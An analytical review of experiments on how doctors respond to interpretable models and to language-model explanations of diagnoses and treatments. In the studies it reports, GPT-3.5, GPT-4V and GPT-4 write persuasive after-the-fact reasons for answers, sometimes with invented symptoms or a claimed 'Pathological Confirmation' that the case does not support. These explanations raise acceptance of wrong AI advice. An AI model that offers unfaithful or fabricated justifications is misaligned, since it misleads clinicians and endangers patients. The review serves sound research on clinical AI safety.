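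Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people neglect the number of cases behind a rule. They told one group how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). Among people who saw such figures, plausibility had a correlation of 0.24 with the percentage and a statistically insignificant −0.08 with the number of films. Among people who didn't see them, neither the percentage nor the number of films had a clear effect.

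A doctor might compare two rules for older patients on tablets, one with 80% of patients going home within a week and the other with 90%. The first figure could come from 400 of 500 patients, with a 95% interval of 76% to 83%, and the second from 9 of 10, with an interval of 60% to 98%. The second rule sounds better, although its true figure could easily be lower. Doctors are probably prone to overlooking sample size in this way, since Kliegr and colleagues note that even psychologists with statistical knowledge have shown this bias.

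Kliegr and colleagues suggest giving counts instead of percentages, because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts. In the film experiment, however, participants saw both and still did not favour rules based on more films. Printing "3 of 21 patients died" beside a leaf of the spleen tree may therefore not be enough. Adding an interval of 5% to 35% would show the surgeon how uncertain a rate based on so few patients is, but the experiment did not include intervals.

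### Words that suggest a cause

A developer could introduce the drip rule with either of these sentences:

> Among patients over 70, those who took tablets went home sooner than those who had a drip.

> For patients over 70, tablets shorten the hospital stay.

The records can support the first sentence. The second is a causal claim, and it would be false if the patients on drips were sicker to begin with. A reader could easily miss the difference, because people associate tablets with mild illness and mild illness with a short stay. Psychologists call this way of judging by resemblance the representativeness heuristic.

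Even the word "and" can suggest a cause. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Hertwig and others on the word's several meanings in ordinary language, including that one event followed another and that one event caused another. A reader could take "The patient had a drip and became confused" to mean that the drip caused the confusion.

The five experiments did not compare causal with neutral wording. There is at most a hint in the results for the rules about road accidents, where conditions that seemed relevant did not make a rule more plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest this may be because most of those conditions were regions of the world, which correlate with accidents but don't cause them.

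*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how someone or something reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement good. This distinction helps to show why causal wording is risky. "The algorithm chose tablets because estimated stays were shorter with tablets" is an explanation, while "Give tablets because they shorten the stay" is a justification. A doctor who reads the justification as a report of what the algorithm found will think the evidence for tablets is stronger than it is.

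### When readers prefer a summary

Some readers would rather not see the rules at all. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) worked with a model that predicts arm lymphedema, a lasting swelling that can follow breast cancer treatment. The model consists of several neural networks, and a second algorithm turns their behaviour into 301 rules. Several rules usually apply to the same patient, and each rule has multiple numerical conditions.

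The researchers recruited 30 people, some of them AI specialists and others from fields such as health care. Participants saw the predictions for four realistic patients in three formats: the rules themselves, a radar chart of the patient's risk factors, and a list of those factors with percentages. They rated each format from 1 to 5 for interpretability and usefulness. The rules scored significantly lower than the chart and the list on both, and the specialists' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the others. (With so few people, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.)

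Umbrico and colleagues conclude that careful simplification doesn't make the content less accurate, but ratings can't show this, and the percentages are easy to misread. One list, for a woman with a predicted risk of 27%, gives a weight of 100% to her seven affected lymph nodes and 77% to her never having smoked. The weights depend on how a factor occurs in the rules that apply to her, not on whether it raises or lowers the risk. A reader who doesn't know this might think that not smoking had raised her risk.

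The ranking has a problem too. Search engines use a score called tf-idf to find words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. Umbrico and colleagues treated each rule as a document and each risk factor as a word. They wanted factors that many rules share, so they reversed the score to make low values count as high relevance. Suppose that seven rules apply to a patient, all equally long and with equal weight, and that a factor appears once in each of *k* rules. By the published formula, its score before the reversal is proportional to:

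> *k* × ln(7/*k*)

A factor that appears in all seven rules scores 0 and correctly ranks as the most relevant. But a factor in only one rule scores 1.95 and ranks above a factor in four rules, which scores 2.24. Participants who rated the list as clear and useful had no way to notice this, because they didn't have the rules and so couldn't count how many contained each factor.

### Are readable models safer?

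Rudin argues for interpretable models because people can see what such a model does and correct it when it is wrong. According to Hatherley and colleagues, she also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that small differences in accuracy between methods often matter less than being able to understand the results and handle the data better in the next attempt.

The philosopher Alex London disagrees. In a 2019 article that Hatherley and colleagues discuss, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die if doctors use a less accurate model just so they can understand it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and he thinks they should judge models, like drugs, by whether they help patients. This argument is persuasive for models that have been tested in trials. But most treatment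 rules are based only on estimates from records, so nobody can be sure which of two rules is more accurate.

Hatherley and colleagues defend readable models mainly on the basis of how doctors behave. An accurate model does nothing for patients if doctors ignore it, and they cite research which found that people reject an algorithm's advice more often when they can't see how it works. As an invented example, suppose that doctors choose the best treatment for 70% of patients unaided. An opaque model is right for 90%, but doctors follow it only half the time, while a readable one is right for 85% and they follow it nine times in ten:

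> opaque model: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80%
>
> readable model: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 70 = 83.5%

The readable model does more good despite being less accurate. But if both models were right for only 60% of patients, the same arithmetic would give 65% with the opaque model and 61% with the readable one. Doctors would do more harm with the readable model because they trusted it more. Both calculations assume that doctors are equally good at spotting wrong advice from either model. The argument from acceptance therefore works only if the rules are better than the doctors' own choices, and the review was meant to determine whether they are.

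Rudin's argument avoids this weakness if readers do notice errors. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is sympathetic to readable models but doubts that simplicity guarantees as much as its defenders hope. He cites a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that people struggle to detect glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they have too much information to take in. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, so an expert who sees every variable in a model may still not know whether a relationship is causal or spurious.

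Grote also questions whether readable models can be sharply separated from the rest. Many medical models that developers describe as interpretable are neural networks with a readable part built in. One of his examples is a 2021 mammogram system that compares a suspicious area with typical cases it has learned. On the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, radiologists scored 0.91 and the system about 0.84. It was still unknown whether the system reduces diagnostic errors when doctors use it.

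He still prefers models that people understand reasonably well and that behave consistently across hospitals, even if others do better under ideal conditions. For treatment rules, this seems right for developers. They can trace an odd condition back to the records, as Gennatas and colleagues did with the coma scores, but a doctor who has only the rule's text can't.

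## Free-text explanations written by language models

A developer can ask a language model to write the reasons for a finished treatment rule. The result will probably read like a competent doctor's explanation, even if the rule is reversed. If the rule gives an 82-year-old woman with pneumonia tablets instead of a drip, the reasons will probably be that drips keep older patients in bed, that the needle site can become infected and that many antibiotics work nearly as well by mouth. If the rule gives her a drip, the reasons will probably be that older patients may vomit or forget their tablets and that a serious infection needs a reliable dose from the first hour.

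The drip rule can't be reversed like this because it gives the same recommendation for every patient over 70. A doctor can't work out from a paragraph about one woman what the system would recommend for the next patient.

### Reasons written to order

Researchers often produce explanations by giving a language model an answer and asking it to justify it. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, gave GPT-3.5 a patient's complaints and a diagnosis, and asked it to explain why the complaints corresponded to the diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained their own models to diagnose skin disease from photographs. They then gave each photograph and predicted diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and asked it to give reasons for the diagnosis.

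GPT-4V got the same instructions when the diagnostic model's prediction was wrong. It had to list only features it was certain of and add nothing else, so it had little opportunity to dispute the prediction. In one case, the diagnostic model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented signs but often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.

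When one model makes a diagnosis and a different model writes the explanation, the explanation can't show how the diagnostic model reached its answer. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a 2026 review of AI for ear infections, describes a similar arrangement and warns that a convincing paragraph can't settle an uncertain diagnosis.

A model's stated reasons may not have contributed to a diagnosis even when the same model produces both. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients and explain its reasoning step by step. In their published example, GPT-4 names the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, in the first sentence and gives its reasons afterwards. Because GPT-4 writes one word after another, those reasons can't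 have helped it choose the diagnosis.

The diagnosis was right, but one of the reasons given for it is headed "Pathological Confirmation" and refers to surgeons removing the eye to get tissue. The case description doesn't report what the tissue showed, so nothing had been confirmed. A radiologist could discover this by rereading the case, but only if she already doubted the heading.

Umerenkov and colleagues tried to measure how often such explanations contain mistakes. Three doctors checked 388 explanations of diagnoses they all accepted. At least two doctors found an error in 5% of the explanations, and at least one found an error in 30%. The true rate is probably between these figures, since many concerns that only one doctor raised turned out to be valid.

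One of the researchers, with medical training, then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had rejected and found invented symptoms in 24 of them. The doctors' comments mentioned invented symptoms in only 12. An invented symptom should be the easiest error to catch, because the reader only has to compare the explanation with the patient's complaints. Newer models probably invent less than GPT-3.5, but that doesn't make readers better at checking.

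### More agreement, right or wrong

The same three doctors also took part in a test of whether explanations affect their judgement. They first judged whether about 500 diagnoses, each shown with an explanation, were valid hypotheses. Later they judged mostly the same diagnoses without explanations.

| Diagnoses the doctor accepted | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the explanation | 38 | 39 | 48 |
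| Only without the explanation | 11 | 17 | 7 |

The explanations raised agreement by about five to nine percentage points. Doctors sometimes change their answers at random, but those changes should go in both directions about equally. The fixed order is a bigger weakness. It could hide part of the effect if doctors remembered and repeated their first answers, or make the effect look larger if they became stricter over time.

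The diagnoses came from the patients' own doctors, so most were presumably right, and some of the extra agreement may have been with correct diagnoses. To find out whether text also makes people accept wrong answers, researchers have to include wrong answers on purpose.

Xu and colleagues studied 623 people with no medical training. Each person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or an ordinary mole, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V.

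| Help in addition to the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because there were only two possible answers, both columns measure how many more people agreed with the AI. Adding the written explanation to the prediction increased agreement by another 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. The explanation made people more likely to go along with the AI, but no better at recognising its mistakes.

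They still did better on average with the explanation, because the AI was usually right:

> (10 × 4.8 − 2 × 6.5) / 12 = +2.9 points

If the AI had been right about only six of the twelve photographs, the same explanations would have lowered accuracy:

> (6 × 4.8 − 6 × 6.5) / 12 = −0.9 points

Poor explanations were persuasive too. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read text did 11.7 points better than people who saw heatmaps and 9.2 points better than those who saw similar images. Being persuaded helped them only because the AI was right. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article on the study, that people without medical training found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

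### Did the physicians resist?

Xu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin diseases, without the patient's age or medical history, and had them type in up to three diagnoses for each. Without help, the physicians put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. An AI's predictions raised this by about 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, with or without an explanation.

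Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from bad advice. The published version of their paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall".

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time cannot become much less accurate. If a physician mistakes Lyme disease for ringworm and then switches to the AI's wrong diagnosis of eczema, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays at zero. The physicians made about 380 decisions in cases where the AI was wrong. If they were right by themselves in 11.5% of those cases, only about 44 decisions, spread over four kinds of help, could have shown someone giving up a correct diagnosis.

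The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help they put the right disease first in only about 33% and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. A doctor who mostly ignores the AI will resist its mistakes but also miss its correct answers.

The written explanation helped the physicians least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. But there is no sign that the explanation improved these physicians' diagnoses beyond what the prediction alone did.

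Free-text explanations may have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. Among physicians who read them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better with text than with the other kinds of help. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians distrusted the text and therefore thought harder. If other studies confirm the result, it would be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague. However, if the groups were equal in size, only about 38 physicians read the explanations.

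The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Half of the participants decided after seeing the AI's answer, then decided again with it hidden. The others decided alone first. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, but their main results show no difference in final accuracy. However, among physicians who read explanations, the share who were "deferential", meaning they got no cases right when the AI was wrong, was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI first.

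That is a large difference, but it comes from few people. If the eight groups were equal in size, each would have about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points would be three or four of them. The label "deferential" is also misleading for a task this hard. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still get two such cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and would be counted as deferential.

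Participants labelled deferential also did worse without help. This isn't surprising, because anyone who makes many mistakes is more likely to get that label, whether or not the AI caused the mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, which may also be true.

Doctors' own impressions may not be a reliable guide to whether a model's advice sways them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study with German trainees in general practice, one participant said of using language models for ideas, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The participant may be right, but the doctors who accepted more diagnoses after reading GPT-3.5's explanations might well have said the same.

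### A citation that seems to support the answer

A language model can also support its answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. This ought to be safer than letting it write its own reasons, since the passages are real and the doctor can read them.

Chanda and colleagues tested this in the dermatology experiment described earlier. The 46 physicians made 736 decisions, and their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They saw the letter of the model's chosen answer and the passages it cited, but none of its prose, so persuasive writing can't explain the result. A language model highlighted the relevant sentences without knowing which answer the system had chosen.

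The following table covers the cases in which either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first. "Support" means the physician thought at least one passage supported the model's answer.

| What the physician did | With support | Without support |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the right answer when the model was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up the right answer when the model was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

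Physicians resisted wrong answers in 34.8% of cases when they saw support, compared with 92% when they saw none. Without support, they were 26 percentage points more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong. With support, this gap was only 12 points, so they followed the model more often but distinguished less between right and wrong answers.

Relying on a supporting passage was reasonable, however. Among these disagreements, the model was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) when she did not. In the second group, the physicians rejected the model's answer too often, turning down 33 right answers and 23 wrong ones. Across all 219 disagreements, they ended up with the right answer in 141, but would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the model.

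A genuine passage can seem to support a wrong answer. For example, a model asked which antibiotic to give a pregnant woman with pneumonia might pick doxycycline and cite a textbook passage explaining that doxycycline treats pneumonia. The passage is true, but it leaves out that doctors generally avoid this drug in pregnancy. A physician who asks whether the passage is relevant will say yes, because it names the right disease and the chosen drug. To reject the answer, she has to notice what is missing. Chanda and colleagues think that the physicians in their study often failed to distinguish a passage on the right topic from one that established the answer.

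Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random, so the experiment doesn't prove that citations caused the physicians to give up right answers. The groups are also small, so the size of the difference in resistance is very uncertain, though it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 95% interval for resistance is 17% to 53% with support and 79% to 100% without it.

Chanda and colleagues cite a study by Ding and colleagues that makes a causal effect more believable. In that study, citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. But the participants were not experts, and they reported how much they trusted an answer instead of deciding whether to change their own.

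### One diagnosis or a list of five

How a language model presents its reasons might also affect the reader. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of text written by GPT-4. The standard text gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, the list gave five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the step-by-step text gave one diagnosis with detailed reasons.

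| Text from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The step-by-step group did 7.2 points better than the standard group and 9.7 points better than the group with the list. Length alone can't explain this, since the lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step texts (about 209 words against 189). The radiologists rated all three kinds as similarly helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the difference.

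Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps radiologists to recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists followed its diagnoses only partly support this:

| Text from GPT-4 | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 91% to 94% | 30% |

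(The ranges are there because Spitzer and colleagues report separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. No step-by-step text combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation.)

Radiologists who read the detailed reasons were apparently more willing to accept correct diagnoses, but they followed wrong ones about as often as those who read the standard text. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%), which suggests they may not have been checking the reasoning. Perhaps they already knew the answer and paid little attention to the explanation.

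Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 diagnoses right with the step-by-step prompt than with the standard prompt. One case in 20 is five percentage points of accuracy, so that diagnosis could account for much of the 7.2-point difference if most radiologists followed it. Step-by-step text still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three texts were equally right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this last comparison leaves out the cases in which advice made the most difference.

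The list of five diagnoses is the clearer warning, because radiologists who read it followed GPT-4's first choice in most of the cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diagnoses makes the list look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. They cite older research in which people judging diagrams of possible faults overlooked causes that the diagrams omitted. Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, so it is surprising that a language model's list could have the opposite effect.

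### Why the results differ

Explanations misled lay people, did little for primary care physicians and seemed to help radiologists. Differences in expertise are one likely reason. The lead researcher, Xu, told Columbia DBMI that experts can compare an explanation with what they know, but less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. The 320 medical students in his study did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more.

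But expertise alone isn't enough. The physicians who gave up right answers in Chanda and colleagues' experiment worked in dermatology, and 20 of the 46 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Without help, they did much better than the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, so they had many more right answers to give up. However, their task was different and let them choose answers from a list.

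It also matters whether readers can check the text against the case. A radiologist who reads that there are masses in the liver can look at the scan. Someone without training can look for an uneven border on a mole but, after reading about one in an explanation, may see it in any mole. A doctor who reads a true passage about doxycycline can check every word and still miss the problem, because the passage doesn't mention pregnancy.

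The studies used different comparisons to test the text. Umerenkov and colleagues compared a diagnosis plus an explanation with the same diagnosis alone, which is a fair test of the explanation except that the order was fixed. Xu and colleagues compared text with a prediction alone and with other kinds of explanation. Spitzer and colleagues compared longer texts with a short one, but the diagnoses changed along with the format. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the model's answers without citations.

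Studies comparing explained advice with unexplained advice have found modest benefits at most. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy was 2.8 points higher when the AI explained its predictions. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a 2026 review, describes another study in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate, which is a bad result if some of the advice is wrong.

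According to *AI Consilium* (2026), reviews published that year found that clinicians diagnose better on average with a language model, but the improvement varies with the model, the study design and the type of case.

### What would have to hold for treatment rules

Almost all of these tasks were diagnostic. Chanda and colleagues included many treatment questions, and accuracy improved on every type of question, but they don't report separately how often physicians gave up right answers about treatment. The findings would apply to treatment only if doctors read reasons for a treatment much as they read reasons for a diagnosis, and are about as likely to notice when the reasons are wrong.

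Doctors may be less able to check the reasons for a treatment than the reasons for a diagnosis. The reasons for a diagnosis mostly point to things that are already there, such as a mass on a scan, while the reasons for a treatment also predict what will happen. Given the explanation "She is frail, so tablets will get her home sooner", a doctor can check whether the patient is frail but not how long she would stay on a drip. However, doctors often have firm habits about treatment, so they may be harder to persuade about it than about an unfamiliar rash. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

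The findings would also have to apply to rules, not only to advice about one patient. A language model asked to explain why patients over 70 should get tablets would probably write about falls, confusion and infected needle sites. Unless asked, it might not mention that doctors may have given the drip to the sickest patients, which is the objection a reviewer most needs to consider. The junior doctor might then drop her objection for reasons that did not come from the records behind the rule.

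Umerenkov and colleagues had a model predict diagnoses from patients' complaints alone. Two of the three doctors who reviewed them accepted these predictions significantly more often than the diagnoses from the patients' own doctors. The researchers don't think the model was better at diagnosis. The patients' own doctors had examined them and knew things the written complaints left out, so their diagnoses fitted the text less well.

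A treatment rule learned from records has an advantage over the original doctor when reviewers see only the written record. If nobody wrote down how ill a patient looked, a reviewer may find tablets easier to justify than the treatment the doctor chose, and a language model that reads the same record can supply the justification. A fair comparison would need a written case that includes whatever influenced the doctor's choice.

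*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, cites earlier work on sepsis treatment recommendations in which clinicians found comparisons between alternative treatments particularly persuasive. For patient A, such a comparison might read "about nine days with tablets, eleven with a drip". These predictions, from the earlier example, would be wrong if she was sicker than her records show. A language model could add a plausible medical reason for the two-day difference even if no such difference existed.

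## Experiments in which doctors choose treatments with AI advice

Only a few research groups have tested AI advice on doctors choosing a treatment rather than making a diagnosis. In the experiments below, doctors got advice about one patient at a time and never read a complete treatment rule. The results are therefore better evidence of how doctors use a rule's recommendations than of how they would judge the rule if they read it.

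### Doses for patients with sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors keep the patient's blood pressure up with fluids and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, but nobody knows the best doses. The AI Clinician, a 2018 program, learned to recommend doses from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same doses for everyone in a group. Together, these recommendations form a treatment rule that is far too long for a doctor to read.

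Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested AI advice on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor looked at the records of 16 patients on a computer, first four for practice and then 12 of the 24 used in the main experiment. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

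For some patients, the doctor saw only the record. For others, the screen also showed the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same group, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five characteristics in which the patient was most typical of the group.

Nagendran and colleagues compared the doses that doctors chose for the same patient with and without the extra information:

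| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These averages don't account for direction, so 50 ml more and 50 ml less both count as a shift of 50 ml. Doctors differ a lot in how they treat sepsis, so some shift would appear even if the extra information had no effect. This is probably why a shift of 70 ml per hour was not statistically significant.

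The table also doesn't show that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues, because the two sources recommended different doses. A doctor can shift her dose further towards the advice when the advice is further from her own choice.

Adding the explanation made no clear difference. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. Some doctors commented that the listed characteristics made no physiological sense. The explanation also gave little information about the dose. It showed why the AI Clinician had put a patient in a particular group, but not why that group should get less fluid, for example. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a patient with the explanation and 79 without it, so they can't have studied it for long.

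Doses also varied more from doctor to doctor when the advice pointed to a higher dose than they would otherwise have given, and less when it pointed to a lower one. Perhaps most doctors were willing to give less of a drug on a computer's advice, but only some were willing to give more.

These results can't show over-reliance, since nobody knows which doses were right. To test for it, the researchers had to include some dangerous advice.

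### Dangerous advice in a simulated ward

The same group built a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI's advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes how 38 doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis in this room. Each doctor examined the patient, chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. The advice was safe for four patients. For the other two it was a dangerous overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

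The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let about 13 through. Festor and colleagues report 92% in their abstract, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have caught the mistake, but the experiment did not include one.

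A member of the research team played the bedside nurse. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor not to stop the AI's recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and let it go ahead.

These doctors did well compared with those in many diagnostic experiments, but Festor and colleagues had deliberately made the errors extreme. When they tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, 93% of the ratings agreed on which advice was safe. More doctors would presumably have missed subtler errors.

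Even extreme advice may have affected the doses doctors chose. After seeing an unsafe recommendation, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute on average, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so many of them seem to have known they were unsure.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, examined whether the explanations helped doctors to recognise the dangerous advice. The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important patient characteristics, and three past patients who had influenced the advice. The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the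 38 doctors looked.

The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a 37% increase. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a 25% increase that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect doctors from bad advice. But the doctors may well have looked more often at the explanations too when the advice was unsafe. With 19 doctors, the study was too small to tell, as the researchers acknowledge.

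More attention might not have helped anyway. For each patient, the researchers used the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have identified unsafe advice by a difference in its explanation.

### Wrong antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested different explanations separately. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or one of the best (1). Each clinician's score was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

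Each clinician made five treatment choices without advice and twelve with a recommendation that she believed came from an algorithm but that the researchers had written. Eight of the recommendations were for a drug the experts considered best, and four were for a poor one, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others had an empty one that said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A third kind of recommendation came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, and a fourth came with prescribing advice from experts, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep.

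| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing advice | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without a recommendation, the clinicians scored 0.357. Wrong advice lowered the score to 0.299 on average, so some clinicians must have given up a better drug for a worse one. The score was lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of patient features.

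Jacobs and colleagues found that the score with wrong advice and the list, 0.262, was significantly lower than the score without any advice, but this doesn't show that the list misled people. The score was 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation. The published intervals put the difference between these two scores at roughly −0.10 to +0.03, so the list may have had no effect.

The prescribing advice is the explanation most similar to the written reasons a language model might give. Clinicians who read it alongside a wrong recommendation did slightly better than the rest, perhaps because they could check the recommendation against it. For example, if the advice lists drugs to avoid in heart disease, a careful reader can notice when one of them is recommended for a patient with heart disease. But the differences between the explanations were too small to be sure that the advice helped.

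### Sixty patients with an imaginary disease

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, invented a disease, Lyndsay syndrome, and a drug still under development to treat it. Physicians therefore could not compare the AI's advice with what they already knew about the drug, as a psychiatrist can with advice about antidepressants. They saw 60 fictitious patients one after another. For each patient, an AI had supposedly predicted whether the drug was likely to work, labelling half of the patients "highly sensitive" to it and the other half less so. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

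The labels made no difference to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 different physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the right answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

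| Drug and label | Given the drug | Expected recoveries | Rated effectiveness | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, highly sensitive | 89% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, less sensitive | 56% | 48% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, highly sensitive | 78% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, less sensitive | 37% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

The expected recoveries follow from how often the physicians gave the drug. When the drug worked, patients labelled highly sensitive recovered more often only because physicians treated more of them, so the false label could seem true. To discover this, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, 70% of whom recovered in each.

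Physicians needed some untreated patients for comparison, because a physician who followed the label completely would have learned nothing about how highly sensitive patients did without the drug. On average, physicians left only about 3 of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated.

The ratings of the useless drug are more worrying because they were almost the same as those of the effective one. The physicians apparently could not tell a drug that raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points from one that did nothing. Vinas and colleagues describe this as an illusion of causality, in which people who treat often and see many recoveries conclude that the treatment caused them. Alternatively, some physicians may have understood "effectiveness" as the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and close to the ratings for highly sensitive patients. This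 interpretation would not explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other group.

Vinas and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and medical training teaches doctors to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so most probably assumed it had. They saw no medical histories and could only choose whether to treat. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible here, but argue that the physicians' ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they saw.

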